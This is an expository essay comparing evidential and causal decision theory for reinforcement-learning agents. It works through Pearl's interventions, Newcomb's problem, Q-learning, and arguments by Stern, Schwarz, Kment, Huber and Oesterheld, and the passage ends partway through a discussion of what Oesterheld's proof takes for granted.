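# Whether causal decision theory can be a learning agent's decision rule

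## Two rules for choosing, and what a learning agent has to go on

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it is unsure what will follow from its choice. In most versions, the agent gives each possible outcome a number for how good it is (its utility) and weights that number by how probable the outcome is if the agent takes a given action. The sum of these weighted utilities is the action's expected utility, and the agent picks the action with the highest sum. Evidential decision theory (EDT) and causal decision theory (CDT) interpret "if the agent takes a given action" differently. EDT uses the probability of the outcome given the news that the agent took the action, while CDT uses the probability that the outcome would come about if the agent took it.

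Philosophers worked out the difference between the two rules for choosers who already have beliefs about what causes what. A machine that learns by trial and error starts with much less. It tries actions, receives rewards and keeps a record of both. It can follow CDT only if it can calculate the causal quantity from that record.

### The two expected utilities

The rules agree on most everyday choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether she is going to pass the exam or fail it, so she had better not study. She mistakenly treats her chance of passing as fixed, when studying raises it. Both rules correct this mistake. They disagree only when an action is evidence of something it does not help cause, just as heads on the first toss of a coin with an unknown bias is evidence of heads on the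 second.

In EDT the value of an action a is its conditional expected utility, summed over outcomes o:

E[U | a] = Σ P(o | a) U(o)

Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision* (1965) is the classical statement of evidential decision theory. The theory's formula doesn't use the notion of a cause. The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* counts this as an advantage, because a conditional probability is a ratio of two other probabilities, while people have long argued about what a cause is.

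CDT took several forms before the modern one. In a 1972 letter to David Lewis, Robert Stalnaker suggested replacing the conditional probability with the probability of a counterfactual, and Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed the idea in print in 1978:

U(a) = Σ P(if the agent were to do a, o would result) U(o)

This runs into trouble with chancy outcomes. Gallow, in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, gives the example of a bet that costs $100 and pays $1 if a coin lands heads. Suppose there is no fact about how the coin would have landed. Then "you would lose $99" and "you would lose $100" both have probability zero, the awful bet gets a value of zero, and the formula permits taking it. Lewis and Brian Skyrms avoided the problem by averaging over causal hypotheses K instead:

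U(a) = Σ P(K) U(a and K)

For Skyrms, each K is a full specification of the relevant factors that the agent can't influence. For Lewis, it is a hypothesis about how the things the agent cares about depend on what the agent does. Both weight each K by P(K), the agent's confidence in K before it takes account of its own action. EDT's formula, written over the same hypotheses, is identical except that it uses P(K | a) instead of P(K). So the disagreement is about whether the agent may treat its own action as evidence about things it can't affect.

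Howard Sobel and James Joyce give another version, which moves the probability of each possible world onto the worlds that might have been actual had the agent acted differently. Gallow proves that this version gives the same values as the Lewis–Skyrms formula under certain assumptions, chiefly that there is always a fact about what the chances would be under each action. Stalnaker's formula agrees with both only if there is also a fact about which result each action would lead to, and in the coin bet there is none. The choice between these forms makes little difference for a learning agent.

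The modern form borrows from the theory of causal inference that the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed. Christopher Meek and Clark Glymour proposed the connection in 1994, and Pearl and others took it up:

E[U | do(a)] = Σ P(o | do(a)) U(o)

### What do(a) means

A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect, with no loops. A variable's direct causes are called its parents. If the graph includes every common cause of its variables, the probability of any full set of values is the product of the probabilities of each variable's value given its parents' values.

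The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* has a three-variable example. Cheryl sometimes suffers from a potassium deficiency (D). It tends to make her eat a banana on the way to work (B), and it tends to give her a migraine (M). She can't tell when she has the deficiency and notices no craving. Bananas have no effect on migraines, so the graph has one arrow from D to B, another from D to M, and nothing between B and M:

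P(d, b, m) = P(d) P(b | d) P(m | d)

She has the deficiency on 20% of days. On those days she eats a banana with probability 0.9 and gets a migraine with probability 0.9. On other days both probabilities are 0.1.

Suppose someone learns that Cheryl ate a banana today. The probability that she has the deficiency rises from 0.2 to 0.18/0.26, or about 0.69, and the probability of a migraine is then about 0.65. If they learned instead that she hadn't eaten a banana, the probability of a migraine would be about 0.12.

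Now suppose that someone makes her eat the banana, whatever her potassium level. This is an intervention, do(B = 1): it sets B from outside, cuts the arrow from D to B, and leaves everything else as it was. In the formula, the factor for B drops out:

P(d, m | do(B = 1)) = P(d) P(m | d)

In general, an intervention that sets a variable removes that variable's factor from the product, keeps the other factors, and gives probability zero to any set of values that disagrees with the setting. *Local Characterizations of Causal Bayesian Networks* credits this "truncated product" formula to a 1993 paper by Pearl. Under the formula, Cheryl's probability of a migraine is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26, and it is also 0.26 if someone takes the banana away.

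Cheryl values a banana at 1 and a migraine at −20. Under EDT, eating the banana has an expected value of about −12.1 and abstaining has −2.4, so she should abstain. Under CDT, eating has an expected value of −4.2 and abstaining has −5.2, so she should eat it.

The deficiency is a confounder because it causes both the action and the outcome, and Cheryl does not condition on it. If she could test her potassium before breakfast, the two rules would agree, because once she knew D, eating the banana would give her no further evidence about the migraine.

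A learner can't estimate the consequences of do(B = 1) by counting the days on which it occurred in Cheryl's ordinary life, because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the expression does not name an event in the original probability space. A learner also can't tell from the record alone which causal graph is right, because different graphs can fit the same record. A diary that covered only bananas and migraines would fit Cheryl's graph, but it would also fit a graph in which bananas cause migraines. On that second graph, the probability of a migraine under do(B = 1) is 0.65, and CDT would have her abstain.

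An agent that is unsure of the graph can average over candidates. Schwarz, in *Intervenionist decision theory without interventions*, sets out a proposal by Reuben Stern that puts the Lewis–Skyrms formula and Pearl's together, with a causal model in the role of each K:

U(a) = Σ P(K) Σ P(o | do(a), K) U(o)

All of this treats the agent's choice as something that arrives from outside the graph, which Schwarz, among others, disputes.

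### Newcomb's problem

The standard test case is a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces a clear box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor has already guessed the agent's choice, and put the million in the opaque box only if the guess was one-boxing. Suppose that the predictor is right 90% of the time, whichever choice the agent makes, that the agent assigns probability 0.5 to the opaque box being full before deciding, and that the agent's utility is the amount of money it receives.

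| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

EDT uses the probability that the box is full given the choice, which is 0.9 for one-boxing and 0.1 for two-boxing:

- One box: 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $0 = $900,000
- Both boxes: 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000

In CDT the choice has no effect on what is already in the box, so the probability stays at 0.5 for both options:

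- One box: 0.5 × $1,000,000 + 0.5 × $0 = $500,000
- Both boxes: 0.5 × $1,001,000 + 0.5 × $1,000 = $501,000

So an agent following EDT takes one box and an agent following CDT takes both. The causal structure is much like that of Cheryl's case. Some prior disposition of the agent causes both its choice and the prediction, and the prediction determines what is in the box.

Neither theory's recommendation depends much on the exact numbers. EDT favours one box as soon as the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time, and CDT favours both boxes by exactly $1,000, whatever the probability that the box is full. But that probability, and so the causal value of each option, should depend on what the agent expects itself to do. With a 90% predictor, 0.5 is the right probability only for an agent that thinks it is equally likely to take one box or both. An agent certain that it will take both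 should put the chance of a full box at 0.1, which gives causal values of $100,000 for one box and $101,000 for both.

Defenders of one-boxing point out that people who take one box nearly always leave with a million, while people who take both nearly always leave with a thousand. Defenders of two-boxing argue that a friend who had seen inside the opaque box would recommend taking both, whether it was full or empty. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* compares rich one-boxers to business-class passengers, who are richer than economy passengers but not because of their tickets. Philosophers have not reached a consensus after more than fifty years.

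Newcomb's problem is unrealistic, but its structure appears in other decisions, such as a prisoner's dilemma between two people who think alike, where each player's move is evidence of the other's. A decision is Newcomb-like if its outcome is correlated with the agent's action or policy through something the action does not cause, such as a prediction.

The argument from results has special weight for a learning agent, because results are all it has to go on. If an agent plays the game thousands of times against a predictor that correctly predicts each individual choice 90% of the time, it will average about $900,000 when it one-boxes and about $101,000 when it two-boxes. The agent can't learn from those two averages that the extra $1,000 was available every time. Predictors that read the agent's policy instead are a further complication.

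### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies agents of this kind. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy 2024) describes the usual set-up at length. The agent is in some state s and picks an action a according to its policy, a rule that gives each action a probability in each state. The environment then returns a reward r, which is a number, and a new state s′. The agent aims to find a policy that maximizes the expected sum of rewards, often with later rewards counting for less.

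Some methods adjust the policy directly. A value-based learner instead estimates Q(s, a), the total future reward to expect from taking action a in state s and choosing well afterwards, and mostly takes the action with the highest estimate. The best-known method, Q-learning, has a one-line update:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here η is the learning rate and γ, between 0 and 1, is the discount on the future. The maximum is over the actions a′ available in the new state. The bracket is the gap between what the agent has just found and what it expected, and the update closes a fraction η of that gap. For a single choice that the agent faces again and again, there is no later state to worry about, and the rule shrinks to the "stateless" form in *An Evolutionary Computation Framework for Multi-Agent Q-Learning with Mean-Field Environmental Feedback* (2026):

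Q(a) ← Q(a) + η (r − Q(a))

The agent updates only its estimate for the action it took. Suppose a Newcomb player starts with an estimate of zero for one-boxing and has η = 0.1. Finding a full box moves the estimate to $100,000, a second full box moves it to $190,000, and an empty one brings it down to $171,000. With a constant η, the estimate is a running average that gives more weight to recent trials. If η is instead 1/n on the nth trial of an action, Q(a) is exactly the mean of the rewards that followed that action.

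A learner that always took the action with the highest estimate might never find out that another was better, so it has to explore. Under the epsilon-greedy rule, it takes the action with the highest estimate with probability 1 − ε and otherwise picks at random among all the actions. Under the softmax (or Boltzmann) rule, it takes each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q/τ), where Q is the action's estimated value and a higher temperature τ means more exploration. Murphy compares the two rules for a pair of actions, with ε = 0.1 and τ = 1. When the estimates are 4.9 and 5.1, epsilon-greedy gives the action with the lower estimate a probability of 0.05 and softmax gives it 0.45. When they are 1 and 9, epsilon-greedy still gives it 0.05, while softmax gives it almost zero. The epsilon-greedy learner therefore sometimes chooses at random without using its estimates, while the softmax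 learner always chooses at random with probabilities that depend on them.

If a Q-learner with a separate table entry for each state-action pair tries every pair infinitely often, and its learning rate shrinks in the right way, its estimates converge to the optimal values. This guarantee applies to environments where the state and action determine the probabilities of the next state and reward. In Newcomb's problem, the reward also depends on a prediction that the agent doesn't see.

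### From the record to the causal quantity

A learner that faces the same choice repeatedly has as data a list of pairs, (a₁, r₁), (a₂, r₂) and so on, each giving an action it took and the reward it received. If conditions stay stable, its average reward over the trials where it took action a approaches E[U | a], with reward standing in for utility. CDT instead evaluates a by E[U | do(a)].

The two rules can rank the actions in opposite orders. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) describes a clinic with two treatments, where doctors give treatment 0 to the oldest fifth of the patients and treatment 1 to everyone else. Younger patients are more likely to recover, and treatment 0 works better across all the clinic's patients. For one value of the example's free parameter, a learner that watches the doctors sees nobody recover on treatment 0 and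 25% recover on treatment 1. If it assigned the treatments itself, without regard to age, 40% would recover on treatment 0 and 20% on treatment 1. Q-learning can train on records of somebody else's decisions, and it then clearly risks preferring the worse action.

It is less clear whether a learner's own actions are interventions. Bareinboim and colleagues define them that way. In their definitions, an agent following a policy observes the state, selects a value for the action, and intervenes to set the action to that value. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) likewise treats actions as interventions, though it warns that an action's average reward can reflect the favourable conditions in which the agent chose it. If the learner's actions are interventions, E[U | a] and E[U | do(a)] are equal and CDT needs only the tally. But a learner's action results from its policy, which resulted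 from its training and circumstances, and a predictor may have had access to any of these. If the learner's actions are not interventions, it needs some other justification for inferring E[U | do(a)] from E[U | a].

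## Whether choosing an action is an intervention

People who call an agent's choice an intervention may be making either of two claims. The claim about deliberation is that when the agent compares its options, it should treat each one as coming from outside the causal system, and so ignore what the option would reveal about its own causes. The claim about data is that the agent's past actions and the rewards that followed are the results of an experiment, so the average reward after action a estimates E[U | do(a)]. Either claim could be true without the other. Cheryl can sensibly decide to ignore what eating a banana would reveal about her potassium, even though her diary records many bananas that she ate because of a deficiency. The philosophical literature mostly discusses the claim about deliberation, but the learner's problem with its record depends on the claim about data.

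### The conditions, and a machine that tries to meet them

In ordinary English, intervening is something a person does on purpose. The technical term has nothing to do with purpose. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* explains, older theories that tied causation to manipulation gave human action the central role, and the newer framework of Pearl and others does not. An intervention on an action A is an event I, with a node of its own in the causal graph, that meets four conditions:

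- It sets A: once I has occurred, A's value is certain.
- It overrides A's other causes, which then make no difference to A.
- It reaches the outcome only through A.
- It is independent of the outcome's other causes.

In *An Interventionist's Guide to Exotic Choice*, Stern describes I as an exogenous deterministic cause of the act, where "exogenous" means that nothing else in the graph causes I. Independence then follows from the causal Markov condition, under which two variables can be correlated only if one causes the other, they share a cause, or both cause something the agent has already observed.

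Experimenters take deliberate steps to meet these conditions. Suppose people who take a certain substance get a disease less often, perhaps because health-conscious people both take the substance and exercise. In an example from Schwarz, an experimenter pays a treatment group to take it. The payment makes them take it whether or not they care about their health, and the experimenter doesn't choose whom to pay based on who exercises.

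Suppose a program acts on a trained policy, and its state, code and training together determine what it does. The natural candidate for I is the program's decision, the computation that ends in the action. If the hardware works, the decision sets the action. But it doesn't override the action's usual causes, because the trained weights and the current input cause the action by producing the decision. So the decision isn't exogenous. In most environments it affects the outcome only through the action. Whether it meets the independence condition depends on the environment.

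If the program is choosing between two slot machines whose payouts are stable and unrelated to its weights, independence holds. The action is fully caused, but the average payout after each action still estimates the causal quantity, because the action's causes affect the payout only through the action. In Pearl's theory, E[U | a] equals E[U | do(a)] whenever the action and the outcome have no common cause, the outcome doesn't influence the action, and nobody has selected the data by something that both of them affect. A fully caused action can meet these conditions, so determinism alone doesn't undermine the claim about data.

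If a predictor has a copy of the agent's program and fills the opaque box according to what the copy does, then the agent's weights cause both the action and the contents of the box. The decision still sets the action and affects the winnings only through it, but the decision is no longer independent of the other causes of the winnings.

One could instead treat the whole program as the intervention, as when an engineer installs code that takes one box. The code affects the outcome through both the action and the prediction, so this time it violates the requirement that the intervention variable I work only through the action A. An engineer who tossed a coin to decide which code to install would be intervening on the policy, not the action, and some causal models of agents give the policy its own node.

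### Acts and actions

Pearl accepts that choices have causes. In his book *Causality* he separates acts from actions. An act is something an agent did, viewed from outside: it has causes, other people can predict it, and it is evidence of the agent's motives. An action is an option that the agent is still considering, viewed from inside, and the agent treats it as free. Once the agent carries it out, it becomes an act. Pearl, in *Simpson’s Paradox, Actions, Decisions, and Free Will*, a set of lecture slides, draws the contrast as two graphs, one for a "compelled act" and one for a "free act". He repeats a rhyme from the book, according to which the evidence that an act provides about its motives "should never be used to help one decide" whether to choose it. (Some defenders of EDT reply that an agent aware of its own urges has nothing left to learn from its choice, which is known as the tickle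 defence.)

The main example in the slides is a record of 80 patients:

| | Recovered with the drug | Recovered without it |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 18 of 30 | 7 of 10 |
| Women | 2 of 10 | 9 of 30 |
| Everyone | 20 of 40 | 16 of 40 |

The drug seems to help overall but to hurt both men and women. It looks good in the bottom row because men recover more often than women and three quarters of the people who took it were men. Half the patients are men, so giving the drug to everyone would yield a recovery rate of 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4. Withholding it from everyone would yield 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.5, so the right decision is to withhold it.

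Here the treatments in the record are acts and the decision about the next patient is an action. Pearl corrects the record rather than assuming that the freedom of the decision makes it experimental. He needs the causal graph to know how to correct it. If the second variable were blood pressure, for example, which the drug itself changes, the bottom row would be the right one to use. A learner's record consists of choices it has already carried out, so by Pearl's definition it is a record of acts. His distinction therefore supports the claim about deliberation but doesn't settle the claim about data. In *The Curse of Free-Will and the Paradox of Inevitable Regret* (2013), Pearl asks a related question, whether a treatment's effect on the people who took it should guide anybody's decision.

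In the slides, Pearl calls free will an illusion and asks what computational use it could have. Schwarz offers an answer in *The Mystery of Agency*, beginning with the example of Jack, who needs to get to town and can take the bus for £2 or hire a limousine for £2,000. Jack would hire the limousine only if he were immensely rich. Nobody thinks this is a reason to hire it, because people assess an option by its effects rather than its causes.

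Schwarz then considers how to build a robot that reasons the same way. Its options are primitive commands, X₁, X₂ and so on, each of which sends a current down a particular wire. Its database contains what tends to follow from each command in various conditions. For instance, X₂ usually raises the left arm, but presses it against a wall if one is in the way. The database contains nothing about what causes a command. If the robot believed that the past would have been different had it chosen X₂, it might choose X₂ for the sake of that past, which it can't affect. So the robot should represent its commands as interventions. Schwarz thinks that this picture is false of both the robot and us, but that we may have no workable alternative to it.

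This is a good argument for deliberating as if one intervened, and it doesn't depend on any view about free will. But the robot still has to fill its database. Schwarz suggests that it could choose commands at random early in its life and watch what happens. The randomness makes the observations trustworthy. Suppose a fault made the robot issue X₁, the command to roll forward, only on downhill slopes. It could still represent X₁ as an uncaused intervention, and it would conclude that X₁ makes it go fast.

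### One formula for both sides

EDT and CDT may not need separate formulas if they differ only in whether they treat the choice as an intervention. Glymour and Meek proposed this in *Conditioning and Intervening*. They argued that much of the debate was misplaced and depended on the difference between conditioning on an event and conditioning on an action to bring that event about. In their view, everyone should maximise conditional expected utility. Someone who regards the choice as an ordinary event calculates E[U | a], and someone who regards it as an intervention calculates E[U | I = a], where I is the intervention variable. In Newcomb's problem, one-boxing raises the probability of a full box if it counts as an ordinary event, but doesn't change that probability if it counts as an intervention.

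The proposal turns a dispute about rationality into a dispute about fact. It would suit a learner well, because the learner could use a single rule and would only have to know which of its actions were interventions. Schwarz raises three objections to the proposal.

There may be no variable I. A predictor that sees only imperfect signs of the agent's disposition can be fallible even if the disposition fully determines the choice. In that case, nothing can set the choice independently of the disposition. The agent still has a decision to make, as robots do, and decision theory should be able to guide it.

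A possible reply is that do(a) is a supposition, not an event. *The entangled dimensions of decision theory*, a LessWrong post, presents EDT and CDT as rules for supposing the same act. In EDT the agent supposes that it learns of its choice, and in CDT it supposes that something causally sets the choice. Stern mentions a similar reading of Pearl's notation. An agent can suppose something that couldn't happen, so this reply meets the objection as far as deliberation goes. It doesn't help with data, because supposing an act doesn't add a trial to the record.

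Schwarz's next objection grants that I exists. Suppose that random electromagnetic fluctuations in the agent's muscles sometimes make it take one box or two. The fluctuations meet all the conditions for an intervention, but the agent has no control over them, and they don't respond to its beliefs or desires. So it would be odd to evaluate one-boxing by asking what to expect when a twitch causes it. I think Schwarz is right about that, but these trials could still be useful to a learner. If the predictor couldn't foresee the twitches, the trials in which a twitch moved the agent's hand form a randomised experiment. If the learner could pick those trials out of its record, the average utility of each action in them would estimate E[U | do(a)].

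The remaining objection, which Schwarz takes from Stern, matters most for an agent that is still learning. Suppose the agent is certain that its intervention I has no causal connection with some outcome O, but doesn't know the chances involved. It gives probability 0.5 to each of two hypotheses. Under H₁, I = 1 and O = 1 each have a chance of 0.9. Under H₂, each has a chance of 0.1. Under either hypothesis the two are independent. If the agent now conditions on I = 1, it becomes more confident in H₁:

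P(H₁ | I = 1) = (0.9 × 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.9

P(O = 1 | I = 1) = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

Without that news the probability of O = 1 was 0.5, and given the opposite news it would be 0.18. If O = 1 means cancer, the agent will avoid the intervention, although it is sure that the intervention doesn't cause cancer. The correlation comes entirely from the agent's uncertainty about the chances, and a learner always has some such uncertainty.

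*Interventionist decision theory* (Stern, 2017) avoids this by returning to Lewis's form of CDT, in which the agent doesn't treat its choice as evidence about the hypotheses. The probability of O = 1 is then 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5 for both options. According to Stern, this form captures the causal theorist's conviction that a correlation between what the agent does and what it can't cause shouldn't affect the choice.

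Schwarz at first thought that this repair made interventions redundant. In Newcomb's problem, the agent could use one causal model in which the opaque box is certainly full and another in which it is certainly empty. Within each model, the choice gives no further evidence about what is in that box, so the agent should take both boxes even if it conditions on an ordinary act rather than an intervention.

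Schwarz changed his mind after talking with Stern. In *IDT again*, he explains that causal modellers usually require every arrow in a graph to represent a difference that one variable makes to another. If the box is certain to be empty, the prediction makes no difference to it, and the arrow from the prediction to the box fails this requirement. So in the orthodox framework Newcomb's problem has to be a single model, at least when the agent knows the predictor's success rate. In that model the agent needs its choice to be an intervention, but it has good reason to doubt that it is, since it should expect the predictor to have foreseen whatever it decides. Independence therefore fails again, and Schwarz concluded that even Stern's theory would recommend acting on a spurious correlation here.

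### Knowing part of the outcome in advance

Even an agent that can safely treat its choice as an intervention may choose badly if it already knows something about the result. Stern calls such choices exotic. In one of his examples, which he credits to Nevin Climenhaga, a burglar will pick one of 1,000 houses at random tonight and break down the door if necessary. The agent owns one of the houses and sees in an infallible crystal ball that its door will be down tomorrow morning. The agent could kick the door down itself now, but would get a sore foot.

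If the agent doesn't kick, the burglar will probably be the one who breaks the door. If it does kick, the kick explains the fallen door, and the probability of a burglary drops back to 1 in 1,000. The burglar and the kick are unrelated, but observing their common effect makes each evidence about the other. An agent that follows Glymour and Meek's rule will therefore kick down its own door if it cares enough about its possessions. On causal grounds it shouldn't, because the kick has no influence on whom the burglar picks.

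Stern proposes that the agent should also treat the evidence as an intervention. It should update on the door having been made to fall by something unconnected with the kick or the burglar. The probability of a burglary is then 1 in 1,000 whether or not the agent kicks, so it need not kick the door and hurt its foot.

The justification has to be unusual, because the crystal ball showed only that the door would be down, not why. Stern draws on a conception of choice he finds in the philosopher Frank Ramsey, who wrote in 1929 that our present volitions are, for us, irrelevant to the past. For Stern, a choice is genuine only if the agent treats it as uncaused by the factors under consideration, and also as irrelevant to anything the agent already has evidence about. The first condition ensures the second except in exotic cases. Stern says explicitly that the agent needn't believe the door will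 fall for independent reasons. It only sets the other possibilities aside while it deliberates.

So this is only a theory of deliberation. A learner that stored the altered update in its memory would hold beliefs that Stern doesn't count as rational. He also concedes that the case might be the start of an argument against CDT, because it may force a causal theorist to give up the Bayesian rule of conditioning on exactly what one has learned.

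### Intervening as a kind of conditioning

Where Stern gives up ordinary updating to save the causal verdict, Huber, in *Intervening is Conditioning*, argues that the causal verdict is an ordinary conditional one, given enough evidence. Somebody who learns that X = x is true should condition on that. Somebody who learns that X = x *has been made* true knows more, and should condition on more: on X = x together with the values of the background variables, which the intervention leaves as they were. Since the agent usually doesn't know those values, it averages over them:

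P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | x, u) P(u)

Here u ranges over the possible settings of all the exogenous variables. If the causal graph is known, the direct causes of X can replace u. In Cheryl's case the only direct cause of eating a banana is the deficiency, and averaging over it gives 0.26, the same as the truncated product. Huber infers that at least one version of CDT is a form of EDT in which the agent uses its total evidence. Hausman (2010), in *Interventions and Conditional Probabilities*, gives the more usual description of the difference, that conditioning takes the probability distribution as given while intervening changes it. The two descriptions are compatible because Huber's sum uses the weights from before the action, P(u), whereas ordinary conditioning would use P(u | x).

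Huber's result applies to data more directly than the other arguments do. It gives a way to calculate the causal quantity from recorded data without assuming that anyone intervened. For this to work, the data must include the action's causes, or at least enough of them, and each action must sometimes occur in each setting of those causes.

A deterministic agent can't meet the latter requirement if the record is complete. When the background fully determines the action, no trial contains both that background and a different action, so P(y | x, u) is undefined for every action the agent wouldn't have taken. Huber notes that some conditional probabilities in such formulas can be undefined, and that in his setting one can consult the causal model for the missing values. A learner with only its record can't do this. It would have to get the model from elsewhere, or leave some source of variation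 in its actions out of u.

### Agents that take themselves to be determined

The views so far allow an agent to deliberate as if it intervened even when it has every reason to believe that it doesn't. Solomon (2021) objects in *Causal decision theory's predetermination problem* that if the agent's choice may be predetermined, some of the utilities CDT needs are undefined, which leaves the expected utility undefined too. Solomon identifies three possible responses. The agent can assume, against its evidence, that the outcome of its deliberation isn't predetermined. It can give up the reasoning that supports two-boxing in every version of Newcomb's problem. Or it can count outcomes it knows are impossible towards expected utility, which gives the wrong results in a series of cases devised by the philosopher Arif Ahmed.

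Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, discusses one of these cases at length. The agent is certain that determinism is true. Let P be the proposition that yesterday's state of the universe and the laws of nature together guarantee that the agent won't raise its arm. Raising the arm and not raising it are both bets on P:

| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the arm | $10 | −$1 |
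| Don't raise it | $1 | −$10 |

The agent has no influence over P, and raising its arm pays more whether P is true or false, so CDT in its usual forms says the agent should raise its arm. But if it does, P is false and it loses a dollar, whereas if it doesn't, P is true and it wins a dollar. The agent could win the $10 only by doing something that the past and the laws ruled out. An agent that treats its choice as an intervention still gives that outcome some weight, because an intervention by definition leaves P as it was.

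Kment agrees with Ahmed that the agent shouldn't raise its arm. In his view, an agent should hold fixed whatever it knows to be beyond its influence, and should assess each option on the assumption that the option is compatible with those facts. To do otherwise is wishful thinking. This leads to a mixture of the two rules. Let D be the proposition that facts beyond the agent's influence determine whether it does a. With Pearl's notation in place of Kment's counterfactuals, the value of a is

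U(a) = P(D | a is possible) E[U | a, D] + P(not D | a is possible) E[U | do(a), not D]

where "possible" means compatible with the facts that the decision doesn't affect. An agent certain of D should follow EDT, and an agent certain that D is false should follow CDT.

In Newcomb's problem with a 99% accurate predictor and a 50% chance that the opaque box contains the $1 million, an agent certain that it is determined values taking one box at $990,000 and both boxes at $11,000, while an agent certain that it isn't determined values them at $500,000 and $501,000. If the agent is uncertain whether it is determined, the evidential part of the formula dominates because much more money is at stake in it. With the same figures, an agent that thinks it is equally likely to take either option should take one box if it gives more than about a 0.2% probability to being determined.

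On Kment's account, whether a learning program should follow EDT or CDT depends on the source of its randomness. A pseudorandom generator computes its numbers from a stored seed, so past facts determine every action of a program that uses one. A program that knew this about itself should follow EDT. A program that drew its numbers from a physical process it believed to be truly chancy should follow CDT.

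Kment considers an objection involving an agent that first believes that the past gives one option a 99% chance, then a 99.9% chance, and so on, until it finally believes that the past determines its choice. The recommendation is to take two boxes until the last step, when it changes to one box. Kment replies that the relevant beliefs also change abruptly at that step. As long as both options are possible, the possibility of one-boxing provides no evidence about what is in the box. Once the past settles the choice, one-boxing is possible only if the agent is going to one-box, so its possibility is excellent evidence about what is in the box. The reply is consistent, but it won't satisfy anybody who finds it strange that a one-in-a-billion chance of choosing otherwise should change the recommendation.

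James Joyce, a defender of CDT, takes the opposite view. He holds that an agent whose action is determined isn't really facing a choice, so it should evaluate its options on the assumption that its action isn't determined. Kment asks how such an agent would bet on determinism itself if it were very confident that determinism is true. One option pays $1,000,000 if determinism is true and nothing otherwise. The other costs $1,000,000 if determinism is true and pays $1 otherwise. On Joyce's reasoning, the agent should disregard the case it thinks most likely and take the second option, risking $1,000,000 to win $1. Anyone who defends the intervention picture on the grounds that rationality applies only to undetermined choices seems to face the same problem. Schwarz's robot avoids it because Schwarz defends the picture as a useful design, not as something for the robot to believe.

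Kment's argument, like Joyce's, is entirely about deliberation and doesn't depend on how good the agent's data are. Suppose two agents repeatedly face the 99% predictor. One is certain that the past determines each of its choices, and the other is certain that the past always leaves its choice slightly to chance. Both will earn far more on average when they take one box than when they take both. On Kment's account, the first agent should go by those averages and the second shouldn't, yet neither could learn from its record of actions and rewards whether the past determines its choices.

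## The case that learning from reward is evidential decision theory

An agent that ignored that question and relied on its averages would take one box. *Doing what has worked well in the past* (Oesterheld, 2018) argues that in Newcomb-like problems generally, an agent that does what has worked well before ends up following EDT.

The note starts from a doubt about whether anybody can test a decision theory. People who take one box never find out what the opaque box would have held if they had taken both, so experience can't settle an argument about it. But an agent that meets a Newcomb-like problem can still learn from experience, by choosing the kind of action that high rewards have followed in past problems with a similar structure. This rule takes its name, the law of effect, from the psychologist Edward Thorndike, who used it for animals' tendency to repeat behaviour that has had satisfying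 results.

### The argument step by step

Oesterheld calls the result trivial to prove. For a learner that keeps a plain average for each action, the proof can go like this:

1. The learner's average for action a is the total reward from the trials in which it took a, divided by the number of those trials.
2. Equivalently, the average is the sum, over each possible reward r, of r times the fraction of the a-trials that paid r.
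3. If the learner keeps trying a, and those fractions settle down as the trials accumulate, each fraction approaches P(r | a). The average therefore approaches Σ r P(r | a), which is E[R | a].
4. The learner takes the action with the highest average. If reward stands in for utility, that is the action with the highest E[U | a], as EDT requires.

The proof doesn't mention causes. The fraction in step 2 is the same whether the action produced the reward or some earlier event produced both. Pearl ranks questions about association lowest, followed by questions about interventions and then counterfactuals. EDT requires answers only to questions about association, so, as *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) points out, observational data are enough for it, whereas CDT requires interventional data. The same paper sums up EDT as choosing the action with the best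 news value. That makes EDT sound like a theory for people who care more about good news than good results, which may be why, as Oesterheld reports, many people are surprised that EDT amounts to doing what has worked.

Repeated Newcomb's problem illustrates the argument. The predictor foresees each realised action with 90% accuracy, including the actions that the learner picks at random to explore. The learner is epsilon-greedy with ε = 0.1 and starts with both estimates at zero. Suppose it takes both boxes first and finds $1,000. It then keeps taking both boxes, except that exploration makes it take one box on about one trial in 20. The first time it takes one box, it has a 90% chance of finding the million. If it does, its average for one-boxing rises to $1,000,000, while its average for two-boxing is probably near $101,000, so it switches to one-boxing. If the box is empty, it goes back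 to taking both until exploration leads it to take one box again, about 20 trials later.

In the long run, the averages settle at EDT's values, $900,000 for one box and $101,000 for both. A constant learning rate wouldn't change the outcome. With η = 0.1, each estimate would keep fluctuating with a standard deviation of about $69,000, small next to the $799,000 gap between them.

By then the learner takes one box on 95% of trials, and the opaque box is full on 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 86% of them. An agent that used this figure in CDT's formula would value taking one box at $860,000 and taking both at $861,000.

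### What the proof takes for granted

The proof compares past trials "of a similar structure", so its conclusion depends on which trials count as similar. Suppose the learner looks into the opaque box after every choice and later sorts its trials by what it saw. Two-boxing earned $1,000 more than one-boxing both when the box was full and when it was empty, so a learner that compared only trials with the same contents would learn to two-box. The law of effect leads to EDT only if the learner groups full-box and empty-box trials together.

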